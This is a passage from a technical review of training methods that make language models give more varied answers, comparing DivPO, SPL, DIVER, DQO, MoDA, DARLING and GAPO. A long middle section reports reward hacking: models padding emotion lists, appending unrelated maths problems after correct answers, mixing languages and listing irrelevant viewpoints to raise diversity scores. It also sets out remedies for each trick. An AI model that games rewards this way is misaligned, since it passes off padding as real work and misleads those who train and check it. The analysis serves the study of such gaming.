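The paper's other headline figure is that DivPO produced 74.6% more different words than DPO at ρ = 30. Its win rate at that setting was almost 16 points lower than DPO's, although the abstract describes win rates as similar. At ρ = 10, the win rates are similar and DivPO produced about 10% more different words. DivPO at ρ = 30 still beat the untrained model on both measures.

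Small differences in this table may not mean much. At ρ = 1, DivPO should select nearly the same pairs as DPO, yet its model used about five fewer words. The same reward model was also used both to select the pairs and to evaluate the results.

For the title "The Eyes of the World", DPO's 16 lists used "witness" 11 times and "global" 10 times, while DivPO's most frequent word, "omniscient", appeared five times. DivPO's lists also included "ennui" and "perspicacious". When the untrained Llama model turned each list into a one-paragraph story, the stories based on DivPO's words at ρ = 30 had 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's, but scored slightly lower on quality.

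Counting words misses larger patterns in a story, such as its emotional arc and type of opening. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that both still became less varied under training methods meant to preserve diversity.

### Giving rare responses more weight

DivPO uses only two of the sampled responses. Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, keep all the pairs and multiply each pair's loss by a weight:

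δ_c × DPO loss

Here δ_c is the preferred response's deviation, which is its average embedding distance from the other responses to the same prompt. Chung and colleagues subtract the lowest deviation from each one, then rescale the results so that their average is 1. If four responses have average distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, their weights are 0, 0.67, 0.67 and 2.67. A pair in which the most typical response is preferred therefore has no effect. With only two responses, the deviations are equal and the method can't favour either.

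The weight changes how much a pair counts, but not which response is preferred. Training still makes an unusual response less likely if it loses its comparison, whereas DivPO would tend to leave that response out of its pairs.

The training data came from a Reddit forum where people write stories for shared prompts, and upvotes indicated quality. Chung and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using embeddings of meaning, of style, or both. They also applied the weight to ORPO, a related loss that needs no reference model. For Llama, the DPO version with both embeddings came close to the human stories in variety of meaning and was slightly below them in variety of style. Its quality score was close to those of GPT-4o and the other finished models.

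Five of the paper's authors also compared sets of four summarised stories without knowing which model had produced them. They judged the weighted model's set more diverse than GPT-4o's every time. But the unweighted models were also more varied than GPT-4o on the automatic measures, probably because they had learned from many people's stories, so ordinary DPO is the better comparison. The weighted model beat DPO on diversity by 62% to 26% and on quality by 50% to 34%, though the difference in quality was not significant. The evaluators agreed little about which set was more diverse (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the improvement over DPO was hard for readers to see.

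When Chung and colleagues kept at most four responses per prompt, quality fell, possibly because more of the pairs had zero weight. A minimum weight of 0.1 restored quality to DPO's level but lost some of the variety. In the same ablation, weighting produced more variety than DivPO, while DivPO usually had slightly higher quality scores. DivPO selected from human stories in that test, although it was designed to select from the model's own samples.

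### Separating the two parts of the KL penalty

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, leave the pairs alone and change the loss. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), relies on the fact that KL divergence has two parts:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

The entropy H(π) is high when the policy spreads its probability widely. The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is high when the policy produces responses that the reference model considers unlikely. An ordinary KL penalty multiplies both by β. SPL gives entropy its own coefficient, α, so the objective becomes

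expected reward + α × H(π) − β × H(π, π_ref)

The matching loss for a preference pair is

−log σ( α log [π(y_c) / π(y_r)] − β log [π_ref(y_c) / π_ref(y_r)] )

When α equals β, this is ordinary DPO. The new optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y) / α)

For example, suppose that 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% prefer another, and that the reference model gives both the same probability. The preference model turns this split into a reward gap of log 4, so the optimal odds are 4^(1/α) to 1. With β = 0.1, the results are:

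| α | Odds | Share of the majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary DPO) | about 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9999% |
| 0.2 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1.0 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Only α = 1 reproduces the population's split. This setting also weakens the reference model's influence, because β/α is then 0.1, which would turn reference odds of 9 to 1 into about 1.25 to 1.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, but this seems misleading because the penalty counteracts collapse. The problem is that one coefficient controls both how varied the policy is and how closely it follows the reference model.

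The ratio α/β works like a temperature for whole responses. Ordinary temperature flattens the probabilities for each token separately, so a long answer has many chances to go wrong. In one example, DPO at a temperature of 1.4 produced a story that broke down into non-words, while SPL stories at α/β = 2 stayed readable. SPL also preserves the order in which DPO's optimum ranks responses by probability, so the best one remains the most likely.

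Slocum and colleagues tested SPL by training Mistral-7B-Instruct on a dataset of human preferences and pairing each of three measures of quality with each of three measures of variety. SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature in all nine combinations, and in six of them it beat every sampling method they tried. The best settings lay between ordinary DPO and α = 1. Slocum and colleagues suggest that some disagreement in the data is noise, which a model should not reproduce.

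They also trained a Mistral-7B model and tested it on repeated attempts at maths problems. On the hardest grade-school problems, SPL solved 10% more than DPO within 128 attempts and matched DPO's result after only 84. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO did best. Flattening the distribution moves some probability from good answers to bad ones, so it is worthwhile only when a checker can pick out the rare correct answer.

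*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) maximises entropy subject to a constraint on quality, instead of adding entropy to the reward.

### Pairs compared with online rewards

Online rewards give developers more control over the trade-off between separate goals. OP-GRPO can weight coverage five times as heavily as uniqueness, but a preference pair records only which response is better, not by how much or on which measure. To use both goals in DPO, a developer would have to combine the scores before choosing pairs or turn them into weights. DivPO's ρ and SPL's α each control the overall trade-off between quality and variety.

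The frequency of each comparison can also act as a hidden weight. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. When one comparison appeared ten times as often as the others, DPO gave the best response the lowest probability, 0.21, and the average reward fell below its starting value. When all comparisons appeared equally often, the average reward rose. The policy in this example has only one adjustable parameter, so a large model has more room to satisfy all the comparisons. But selecting pairs for variety also changes how often each comparison appears.

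Training on preference pairs usually takes less compute than GRPO, which has to keep generating and scoring responses throughout training. For the keyword task, Lanchantin and colleagues generated and scored 500,000 responses once, then trained for 1,000 steps without sampling any more. Online DivPO loses most of this saving. *Diverse, not Short* reports gains in variety from only 3,000 pairs, selected for diversity, quality and length.

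Like GRPO, pair selection depends on what the model samples, but an offline pool can be larger. A pool of 100 samples has a 63% chance of containing an answer with a probability of 1%, compared with 8% for a GRPO group of eight. GRPO has more chances to sample that answer over repeated steps, while an offline pool stays fixed. SPL doesn't select from new samples, but it still starts from the reference model's probabilities.

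Preference pairs can come from outside the model, as Chung and colleagues' human stories did. *Diverse, not Short* found that the smaller Olmo-2-7B could supply varied training examples for larger models. For online training, the starting model itself has to become more varied, so Solati Dehkordi and Lampos continue pretraining on creative writing before they apply their rewards.

Online pairs can also become less varied as the model's responses do, which may be why online DPO lost much more variety than offline DPO in the persona task. But Lanchantin and colleagues used the online model after 400 steps and the offline one after 50, so longer training may explain part of the difference. The two DivPO runs that used the probability measure both stopped after 50 steps and had almost the same variety, 46.3% online and 45.7% offline.

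## How do models game these rewards, and what stops them?

A program can't measure useful variety directly, so every reward described so far uses a proxy, such as the number of matched viewpoints or the distance between two embeddings. Reward hacking happens when training raises the proxy's score without making the responses more useful. The collapse that GRPO's group mean can cause is a different problem, because in that case the variety reward barely affects the policy. Most documented cases of reward hacking involve extra text that increases the reward without helping the reader.

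### Longer lists

Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with and without OP-GRPO's uniqueness reward and plotted the average length of its responses. The two runs diverged after about step 20. Responses kept getting longer without the uniqueness reward, but their length settled within a stable range when it was included. The reward had no length term, the prompt set no target length, and the only other limit was a cap of 8,000 tokens.

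They call this reward hacking and say the model inflated its output to raise coverage instead of adding distinct perspectives. Their ablation supports part of that description. The longer responses had no better NLI scores than the shorter ones, and those scores were not part of the reward.

Repetition can't account for all the extra text, because about nine in ten listed viewpoints were still distinct by the paper's uniqueness score. The extra text may have been new viewpoints that matched no reference, or longer explanations of the same viewpoints. The length curve counts the list and the summary together, so it doesn't show which.

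Lian, Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem with single words in *AffectGPT-RL* (2026). Their model lists the emotions a person expresses in a video clip, with no fixed vocabulary. A program scores the list against human labels using emotion wheels, charts that group related emotions, so that synonyms count as the same answer. Lian and colleagues used this benchmark score as the reward for GRPO training on 1,000 labelled clips.

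The trained model produced long lists with many redundant emotion words, because the reward did not penalize synonyms of words already listed and each extra word was another chance to match a label. The researchers noticed the problem when they read the model's answers. They would not have found it from the benchmark score, because the long lists raised that score.

To counter this, they multiplied the reward by a factor that falls once the answer has more words than the human label list. The table shows the three versions they tried, for a clip with m = 4 labels and an answer of n words, along with each trained model's test score.

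| Factor when n is greater than m | 5 words | 8 words | 16 words | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 68.39 |
| log m / log n | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 68.05 |
| m / n | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 67.79 |
| 1 / (n − m + 1) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 67.60 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong answers. The strictest one also caused what Lian and colleagues call reward degradation, so they prefer the other two. The model with no penalty has the highest test score, but this is weak evidence that its answers were better, because the test uses the same kind of measure that encouraged the padding. The scores also differ by less than one point.

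The logarithmic penalty can be harsher than the simple ratio when a clip has few labels, although the paper describes it as the mildest. With only one label, log m is zero, so a two-word answer that includes the right emotion gets no reward. With two labels and three words, the logarithmic factor is 0.63 and the simple ratio is 0.67. An implementation would need to handle short label lists separately.

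The ratio m / n would have a recognisable effect on viewpoint coverage. Suppose a response lists n viewpoints and matches k of the m references, with n larger than m. Its penalised coverage would be

(k / m) × (m / n) = k / n

This is validity, so the penalty, like any precision penalty, would also penalize correct answers missing from an incomplete reference list. A list of emotion labels for a short clip is probably more complete than a list of opinions about theft, so the penalty suits AffectGPT-RL better than OP-GRPO.

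### Text after the answer

Models can game a uniqueness reward with a different kind of padding. Any text that makes a response less similar to the others raises its score, even if that text is irrelevant to the question.

Chen and colleagues, who developed DQO, found that their policy gamed the diversity reward when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. At first, their quality reward depended only on the final answer, while the diversity reward used an embedding of the whole response. The policy learned to solve the problem, which earned the quality reward, and then write something unrelated.

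In one printed example, the response correctly works out that Gretchen has 110 coins, then poses a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five and begins to solve it. This response would score as correct on accuracy and probably as varied on a measure of distinct wording, so the fault is obvious only to someone who reads it.

Chen and colleagues' first remedy was to multiply the diversity term by the cosine similarity between the prompt and the response, so that irrelevant text would earn less. The policy then produced padding that resembled the prompt. One response correctly calculates that Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to five hours, then makes up and solves a second problem about how long Bobby walks his dog. The second problem shares a name and a style of arithmetic with the prompt, which can keep the embedding similarity high even though the added text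 does nothing to answer the question.

The second response contains two final-answer markers, one followed by 5 and the other by 14. If it earned the quality reward, the checker must have accepted the first answer and ignored the rest. A program could cut every response after its first final answer before computing the embedding, which would make this padding worthless, but the policy could still put irrelevant text before the answer.

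Chen and colleagues report that the padding did not occur when a reward model scored the complete response. They list the need for such a model as a limitation of DQO, because many reasoning tasks come with an exact answer checker but no reward model. Replacing the checker also makes the reward somewhat less reliable, since a learned scorer can score a wrong solution as correct.

Scoring the whole response doesn't protect quality if the diversity term is too strong. DQO adds a multiple of the identity matrix to the similarity matrix, and a smaller multiple penalizes repetition more. When the multiple is 1, the log-determinant for two unrelated responses is 0.29 higher than for two identical ones. When the multiple is 0.1, it is 1.75 higher.

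Chen and colleagues tested both settings on an instruction-following task. Lowering the multiple from 1 to 0.1 raised the share of distinct four-word sequences from 0.69 to 0.96, but the average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44. On GSM8K, with the diversity weight at 2, the same change lowered first-attempt accuracy from 76.7% to 63.5%. Accuracy within ten attempts fell much less, from 92.7% to 91.3%.

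It is debatable whether to call this gaming, though a user would notice the drop in quality either way. The padded maths answers exploited a part of the response that the quality reward didn't score, while here the reward model scored the whole response and the settings gave variety too much weight.

### Variety in wrong answers

Hu, Zhang and colleagues tested more directly which responses should earn a variety bonus. Their method in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), called DIVER, trains a model on maths problems using GRPO with eight samples per problem. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A response can then earn a bonus of λ times its diversity score, which comes from one of two measures:

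- textual diversity, the average of 1 − BLEU between the response and each of the others, where BLEU measures shared word sequences
- equational diversity, the share of the response's formulas that appear in no other sample.

One study compared four ways of applying the bonus. Giving it to all responses, or only to wrong ones, made responses far longer and severely reduced test accuracy. Giving it to all responses with a length penalty controlled length, but accuracy was still poor. Giving it only to correct responses was the one method that avoided both problems.

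The run with the length penalty shows that length was partly a symptom of another problem. A long, wandering solution shares few word sequences with the others, so it easily earns the bonus, but a short wrong solution can also be unusual. Hu and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that, on a hard question, a model can vary its text much more easily than it can find the answer.

GRPO makes this worse, even when the bonus is small. On a hard problem, all eight responses may be wrong, so their rewards differ only by the bonus. If seven have a diversity score of 0.5 and one rambling response has 0.7, dividing by the standard deviation gives the rambling one an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38. These advantages are the same for any positive bonus weight λ, so lowering λ doesn't help on the problems where gaming is easiest. A correct-only rule does help, because it sets all eight rewards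 to zero.

As further safeguards, DIVER gradually lowers λ during training, so that the model explores more at the start, and caps the diversity score. The same calculation suggests that the cap matters more when all eight responses are correct. In that case, lowering λ doesn't change the advantages until λ reaches zero, but responses above the cap all get the same diversity score, so making one of them stranger earns no extra reward.

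Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that their bonus can't change which policies are best. The proof relies on potential-based reward shaping, which rewards each step for the change in some quantity, here the diversity of the text written so far. Over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel. In the usual result for tasks that end, the quantity has a fixed final value, so the total bonus doesn't depend on what the policy did.

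DIVER's total reward does depend on the final diversity score, which has to remain in the reward to give an incentive for variety. Two correct answers that would otherwise tie can therefore receive different rewards. If the formula had neither the correct-only rule nor the discount factor, a wrong answer with a diversity score of 0.9 would score higher than a correct one with 0.1 whenever λ was above 1.25. The proof therefore doesn't rule out gaming, and the practical protection comes from the correct-only rule, which gives every correct response at least 1 and every wrong one 0.

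That rule alone would not have stopped DQO's padding, because the answer to the Gretchen problem, 110 coins, was correct. DIVER's outputs apparently did not develop the same fault. A judge model that considered completeness, logical consistency, relevance and efficiency ranked DIVER's solutions first in 76.4% of cases, ahead of those from the untrained model and other training methods, which would be surprising if many of them ended with unrelated problems. The cap may have helped, and so may using word overlap and formulas instead of embeddings, but the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the reason.

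Measuring variety only over the opening of each response might also remove the incentive for length. Hu and colleagues tried the first 200, 500 and 1,000 tokens, though they did so to find out how much text the measure needs. Performance was best with the complete response. In maths, two solutions may begin with the same restatement of the problem and take different routes later.

### Other languages and extra words

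*Forty Shades of Blue* says that MoDA's reward has to prevent language switching and verbosity. It reports that without the language penalty, quality fell in some cases because the model mixed languages. Li and colleagues also saw their policy switch languages when they rewarded unusual word sequences, so the problem isn't specific to embedding-based rewards.

MoDA needed a separate language penalty, so if its quality gate was active in those runs, at least some mixed-language responses must have passed it. They could have passed because a reward model may accept a correct answer in the wrong language, and because the threshold for each prompt depends on the initial model's answers, so it isn't necessarily high.

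In another ablation, MoDA was trained on the diversity reward alone, and the results were much worse. This version had the most varied outputs but the lowest accuracy on general tests under normal prompting, and its accuracy collapsed when the prompts included role numbers. The ablation removed both the quality reward and the gate, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

In one example from the paper, the prompt asks for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. Before training, Qwen3-8B named *To Kill a Mockingbird* in all six samples. After training with the full MoDA method, six roles gave six different titles, but three began with *The Night*: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Night Tiger*, *The Midnight Library* and *The Great Gatsby*.

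These are all real and popular novels, but only two or three clearly meet the request for a book that often appears in such lists. A reader who wanted something new might still prefer the second set. Four of the six have "night" in the title, which suggests that the roles found different books by slightly varying a shared starting point. A gate that checks only whether an answer is good enough can let through answers that fit the prompt less well than the common one.

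### Is the format reward open to gaming?

Researchers have reported fewer problems with the format reward. Fu and colleagues saw no systematic strategy that earned a high reward with an invalid format. Their explanation is that an invalid list also loses the coverage reward.

This explanation is convincing for responses with no readable list. The observation is weaker evidence, because the researchers describe only what they happened to see in their own runs, without counting malformed responses or deliberately searching for exploits. Supervised fine-tuning had also already taught the models the layout, so the policy probably produced few broken lists that training could reinforce.

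OP-GRPO's checks for tags, templates and reused names don't test whether an explanation makes sense, so a model can pass all of them with irrelevant opinions. The model is therefore more likely to earn an undeserved reward through poor content than through invalid formatting.

In AffectGPT-RL, a format reward had little effect when used alone, which Lian and colleagues attribute to the supervised stage that came first. Adding it to the accuracy reward improved results further, but using all five rewards together made results worse. If a model has already learned the format and nearly every response earns the format reward, there is little left to exploit, at least until responses tie on all the other rewards.

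For RebuttalAgent, which drafts replies to peer reviewers, a variety reward counteracted gaming instead of causing it. Under rewards for format and quality, its replies became templated and repetitive. A fixed template is a safe way to satisfy a format check because it works for almost any review. The developers added the variety reward to fix this.

### What each remedy leaves open

The remedies restrict different things, so each leaves some form of gaming possible. The last column of the table lists possibilities that follow from how the reward works, and researchers have not observed all of them.

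| Remedy | Reported result | What could still earn reward |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness reward within a response | Length stabilised in OP-GRPO (Fu and colleagues) | Distinct viewpoints that are irrelevant |
| Length penalty | Stopped long word lists in AffectGPT-RL (Lian and colleagues), but accuracy stayed poor in DIVER (Hu and colleagues) | Short responses that are unusual and wrong |
| Variety bonus for correct answers only | Kept length and accuracy under control in DIVER (Hu and colleagues) | Irrelevant text around a correct answer |
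| Similarity to the prompt | Failed in DQO (Chen and colleagues) | Padding on a similar topic |
| Reward model that reads the whole response | Stopped padding in DQO (Chen and colleagues) | Text that the reward model overrates |
| Quality gate | Best accuracy among MoDA's variants, with penalties also in place (*Forty Shades of Blue*) | Answers just above the threshold |
| Distance to the nearest other response | Part of MoDA's reward, with no separate test of its effect on gaming (*Forty Shades of Blue*) | Changes of style or language |

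A length penalty has the clearest limitations. It worked in AffectGPT-RL because the only problem was extra words, and the number of human labels gave a sensible target. It would not be enough in DIVER, where wrong answers could earn the bonus in ways other than adding words. Essays and maths solutions also have no natural length, so a fixed limit can be too generous for one prompt and too strict for another.

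Giving the bonus only to correct answers is the strongest rule when a program can check correctness exactly. It works like a quality gate that is never wrong about the final answer, but it can miss problems in the rest of the response. A reward model that scores the whole response can catch those problems but makes more mistakes. For maths, a natural combination would be to require a correct final answer and then use a reward model to check that the rest of the response is relevant. None of these studies tested that combination.

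Open-ended prompts have no exact checker, so a gate inherits the reward model's preferences. If the reward model favours long responses, padding can help a weak answer pass. Once it passes, the same padding may also increase its distance from the other responses. The quality and diversity scores would then both reward padding, and raising the gate's threshold could make the problem worse.

Rewarding average pairwise distance allows responses to cluster around a few answers. When Chen and colleagues trained DQO with this reward, 85 of 100 city recommendations were New Orleans or Asheville. Scoring each response by its distance from its nearest neighbour deals with this clustering, but it wouldn't help if the copies differed in wording or language, because each would still be some distance from its nearest neighbour.

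### Distinct but irrelevant viewpoints

OP-GRPO's uniqueness reward stops a model from filling its list with repeats, but not from adding viewpoints that have little to do with the prompt. The coverage score doesn't penalize unmatched viewpoints either, because it measures recall but not precision.

Suppose a prompt has five references and a response lists five distinct viewpoints, four of which match a reference. If the response is perfectly formatted, it earns the maximum reward of 1.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 2.0. If the model adds five more viewpoints that are distinct and correctly formatted but irrelevant, the reward is still 2.0, although the share of matching viewpoints falls from 80% to 40%. In a response below the top coverage step, adding viewpoints could raise the reward if one happened to match a missing reference.

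The trained model's printed responses are consistent with this incentive. One prompt, about playing video games when there is no work to do, has five references, and the model lists ten viewpoints. The matching is one-to-one, so at least five of them can't count towards coverage. One of the ten is the right to privacy, on the grounds that people should be free to play without interference. This point is distinct, but it seems to have little to do with the prompt.

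One response doesn't prove that OP-GRPO caused the problem. The model could have learned to write long lists during supervised fine-tuning. ValuePrism also often lists rights as separate viewpoints, so "Right to privacy" might be one of the references. In that case, the reward would have encouraged a weak viewpoint because the reference list contained it. A more complete check would count the unmatched viewpoints at each stage of training and ask people which were relevant.

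The coverage evaluations are unlikely to detect irrelevant additions because the NLI score and Fu and colleagues' version of OvertonBench both measure recall, as the reward does. Their separate quality judge rates helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. An irrelevant viewpoint might lower a response's score, but the judge doesn't check each viewpoint individually and might even rate a longer list as deeper.

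Before training, a developer can look for ways to game the reward by editing good responses and recomputing their scores. Adding an irrelevant viewpoint, appending an unrelated problem to a correct solution, translating one answer in a group or inserting synonyms should not raise the reward. If one of these edits does raise it, training will reward the model for making the same change. This test can't reveal exploits that nobody has thought of, so someone still has to read samples during training, particularly when responses start getting longer but independent scores don't rise.

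## What do trained models gain, and when is variety wanted?

A model can score higher on the reward it was trained on without giving better responses, so a test that works differently from the reward gives stronger evidence of improvement. For each of five methods, the table gives one result from a test close to the reward and one from a test further from it. In each pair of numbers, the first is the score before training. For OP-GRPO, this is the untrained model's score when prompted for several perspectives.

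| Method and model | Close to the reward | Further from the reward |
|---|---|---|
| DARLING, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Qwen3-4B-Base for maths) | Distinct answers on NoveltyBench: 5.28 → 5.49 | Maths problems solved within 128 attempts: 50.2% → 61.0% |
| MoDA, Qwen3-8B | Embedding distance on Infinite-Chat: 0.13 → 0.48 | Score from a learned discriminator: 0.40 → 0.47 |
| GAPO, Qwen2.5-32B | Divergence from an even split on lists (lower is better): 0.43 → 0.06 | Different answers in 500 samples of an open question: 24 → 147 |
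| DGRPO, Qwen3-8B | Embedding distance on NoveltyBench, out of 100: 12.3 → 26.0 | Distinct answers out of 64: 18.1 → 37.1 |
| OP-GRPO, Qwen3-8B | NLI score on OP-V2: 27.3 → 47.2 | OvertonBench: 0.337 → 0.428 |

All ten scores improved, but each comes from the paper that introduced the method, some gains are small, and the two columns sometimes support different conclusions.

### Does DARLING add variety or preserve it?

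Li and colleagues trained one Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model with each of four methods, using the same 10,000 user prompts. GRPO-Unlikeliness, one of the baselines, gives a higher reward to responses that the model assigns a low probability. EQ-Bench is a creative-writing test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet judges the responses to produce a chess-style Elo rating.

| Training | Distinct answers out of 10, NoveltyBench | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | EQ-Bench rating |
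|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 31.9 | 636 |
| Quality only (GRPO) | 2.08 | 48.7 | 659 |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5 | 639 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 3.53 | 45.6 | 724 |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2 | 905 |

DARLING is the only method that didn't lose variety, and it also has the highest quality scores. It gave only 0.21 more distinct answers in ten than the untrained model, which is too small a difference to count as a gain when each row describes a single trained model. The gain is clearer with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, where the number of distinct answers rose from 2.95 to 4.26 with DARLING and fell to 2.31 with quality-only training. The larger model started with less variety, so it had more to gain.

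Li and colleagues sampled the trained models at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, and DARLING's responses combined quality and variety better than GRPO's at both model sizes. Raising the GRPO model's temperature, a simpler way to get more variety, would therefore not have given the same result.

The maths results are stronger evidence because a program checks the answers. With Qwen3-4B-Base, DARLING beat quality-only training by 3.5 points on the first attempt and 7.6 points within 128 attempts. With the 14-billion-parameter version, it also led, by 1.9 and 10.2 points.

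On two of the four competition benchmarks, the smaller model trained only on quality solved slightly fewer problems within 128 attempts than the untrained model. On HMMT, the hardest benchmark, the untrained model solved 27.1% of problems, the quality-only model 26.7% and the model trained with DARLING 39.2%. Quality-only training made the model better at problems it could already sometimes solve, while DARLING also enabled it to solve new ones.

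### Why did a similar reward reduce variety?

In Gao and colleagues' later NoveltyBench experiments, GRPO with a reward for quality and variety lowered the number of distinct answers from 4.33 to 3.51, which seems to contradict DARLING's results on that benchmark. Both studies sampled eight responses per prompt, so group size can't explain the difference.

The rewards look alike but differ in strength. DARLING multiplies quality by the share of other responses that a classifier labels as different. Gao and colleagues multiplied it by 1 + 2D, where D is the average embedding distance to the others. Suppose seven of eight responses give the same answer and the eighth gives another of equal quality. If copies have a distance of 0 and different answers a distance of 0.3, the multipliers are:

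| Reward | Common answer | Rare answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality × share labelled different | 0.14 | 1.00 | 7.0 |
| Quality × (1 + 2D) | 1.09 | 1.60 | 1.5 |

If the rare answer were half as good as the common one, DARLING would still give it the higher reward, but the other formula would not. Subtracting the group's average weakens both rewards, but DARLING's starts out stronger and, by Gao and colleagues' own calculations, loses less.

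The second difference is in the algorithm. DARLING omits GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. When Li and colleagues included it in an ablation, their model showed a similar fall in distinct answers, from a starting level of 5.28 to 3.35. If Gao and colleagues kept the division, that could account for much of the disagreement.

The starting models and quality rewards also differed, and Gao and colleagues omitted the KL penalty that DARLING's objective includes. DARLING's classifier was also trained on the same annotations as NoveltyBench's, an advantage that a reward based on embeddings lacks.

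Other researchers who retrained DARLING got mixed results. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports two versions based on Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, in which training raised the average embedding distance on NoveltyBench from 0.224 to 0.281 and 0.335. But when Albalak and colleagues trained the same model and tested it with reasoning on, the distance hardly changed. The version of DARLING trained on MoDA's data also got worse at grade-school maths, with accuracy on GSM8K falling from 84.5% to 63.5%.

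The evidence that DARLING prevents the loss of variety caused by quality-only training is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes a model more varied than it was at the start.

### MoDA compared with DivPO

*Forty Shades of Blue* compares MoDA with DivPO, which selects good but unusual responses for preference pairs. Both started from Qwen3-8B. MoDA's training used 10,000 prompts, 80% from a general instruction dataset and 20% from Infinite-Chat, a set of open-ended user prompts. The tests include Infinite-Chat and NoveltyBench, as well as HypoBench, where a model proposes hypotheses to explain a dataset, and PreScience, where it writes the title and abstract of a possible future paper. The table gives average embedding distances, with quality scores in brackets, for models with reasoning off.

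| Test | Before training | DivPO | MoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-Chat, unseen prompts | 0.132 | 0.274 | 0.482 |
| NoveltyBench | 0.224 (4.58) | 0.380 (4.87) | 0.470 (5.47) |
| HypoBench | 0.144 (4.03) | 0.198 (3.89) | 0.547 (3.80) |
| PreScience | 0.155 (4.25) | 0.233 (3.96) | 0.176 (3.96) |

MoDA's responses were more varied on three of the four tests. On PreScience, DivPO's responses were more varied and equally good.

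The Infinite-Chat row has no quality scores because the paper instead uses accuracy on seven general tests, such as maths and multiple-choice questions. The paper says that MoDA beats every baseline on both diversity and quality for Infinite-Chat, but it measures diversity on open-ended answers generated with role numbers in the instructions, and accuracy on answers to other questions, generated without role numbers. A model could do well on both measures and still give poor open-ended answers.

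The embedding distances also overlap with MoDA's reward. The discriminator is only a partial check, because this small classifier was trained on labels for whether one response implies another but also takes sentence embeddings as input. On Infinite-Chat, it scored MoDA at 0.472, DivPO at 0.410 and the untrained model at 0.400. Embedding distance gives the same order, but MoDA's increase over the untrained model is 18% on the discriminator and 265% on embedding distance. The scales aren't equivalent, so these percentages don't measure how much of the gain is real, but they do make the 265% figure a poor guide to how different the answers would seem to a reader.

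With reasoning on, MoDA's average distance on Infinite-Chat rose from 0.136 to 0.909. That is a cosine similarity of only 0.09, which is remarkably low for answers to the same prompt. MoDA's NoveltyBench quality score also fell in this setting, so it would be worth having people check whether the Infinite-Chat answers are still relevant.

Role numbers also increase variety without training. MoDA's embedding distance was 77% higher than that of the untrained model prompted with role numbers. If the 77% figure is for Infinite-Chat, prompting alone would reach about 0.27, roughly DivPO's score.

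The general tests are also hard to interpret. With reasoning off, average accuracy rose from 62.9% before training to 73.2% with MoDA and 66.2% with DivPO. More than four fifths of MoDA's gain came from two of the seven tests: TruthfulQA, which rose from 22.2% to 57.9%, and HellaSwag, which rose from 48.4% to 73.4%. Before training, the model scored 64.9% on TruthfulQA with reasoning on, so its 22.2% with reasoning off may partly reflect trouble with the answer format. With reasoning on, MoDA raised the average by only one point, and GSM8K accuracy fell from 90.3% to 83.9%.

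Method rankings also differ between papers. In Li and colleagues' tests of Llama, DARLING gave more distinct answers than DivPO. In *Forty Shades of Blue*, DivPO's responses had larger embedding distances than those of either version of DARLING on Infinite-Chat and NoveltyBench. The models and measures differed, so neither result establishes which method is better.

### From lists to open questions

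GAPO's evidence is easier to interpret because its training task is narrow. Anschel and colleagues rewarded the model for choosing evenly from lists of four to twelve items, then tested it on questions without a list, such as "Name one city anywhere in the world". They collected 500 answers in each of ten categories and counted the distinct ones.

| Model | Before training | After GAPO |
|---|---|---|
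| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 112 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 24 | 147 |

ChatGPT-4o gave 20 different answers on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave nine. GAPO's models seem to have learned to spread their choices in general, since the reward never covered open questions and the models could not have memorised from the lists which cities to name.

Variety also increased in eight writing tasks. In the paper's table, average embedding distance rose from 0.20 to 0.41, or about 105%. The paper's text gives a rise of 160%, from 0.15 to 0.39, but the table's averages are safer to use because they match its individual rows.

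The effect on accuracy was small. Anschel and colleagues used subsets of about 200 questions and averaged five runs. On GSM8K, the score fell from 83.5% to 77.2% under strict matching but rose from 86.5% to 90.5% under flexible matching. This suggests that the model solved at least as many problems but followed the required answer format less often. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, fell by about two points, and the coding score rose by about two.

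An even spread of answers suits a request for a random city, but it is less useful when the valid answers aren't equally good. Anschel and colleagues say that GAPO's reward is hard to extend to such cases.

### Variety and novelty

Training can make a model's answers more varied without adding new ones. For example, a model that usually names Paris and occasionally names Lagos could be trained to name each half the time.

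Albalak and colleagues measure this separately as deviation, the distance from a response to the nearest of 64 responses by the untrained model. They discard responses below a threshold for quality or deviation, then count the distinct answers that remain. The table compares their hint-writing method, creative priming, with DGRPO and DARLING, using 64 responses from Qwen3-8B to each NoveltyBench prompt.

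| Training | Distinct answers | Distinct answers that pass both thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Hints from an untrained model | 20.0 | 4.5 |
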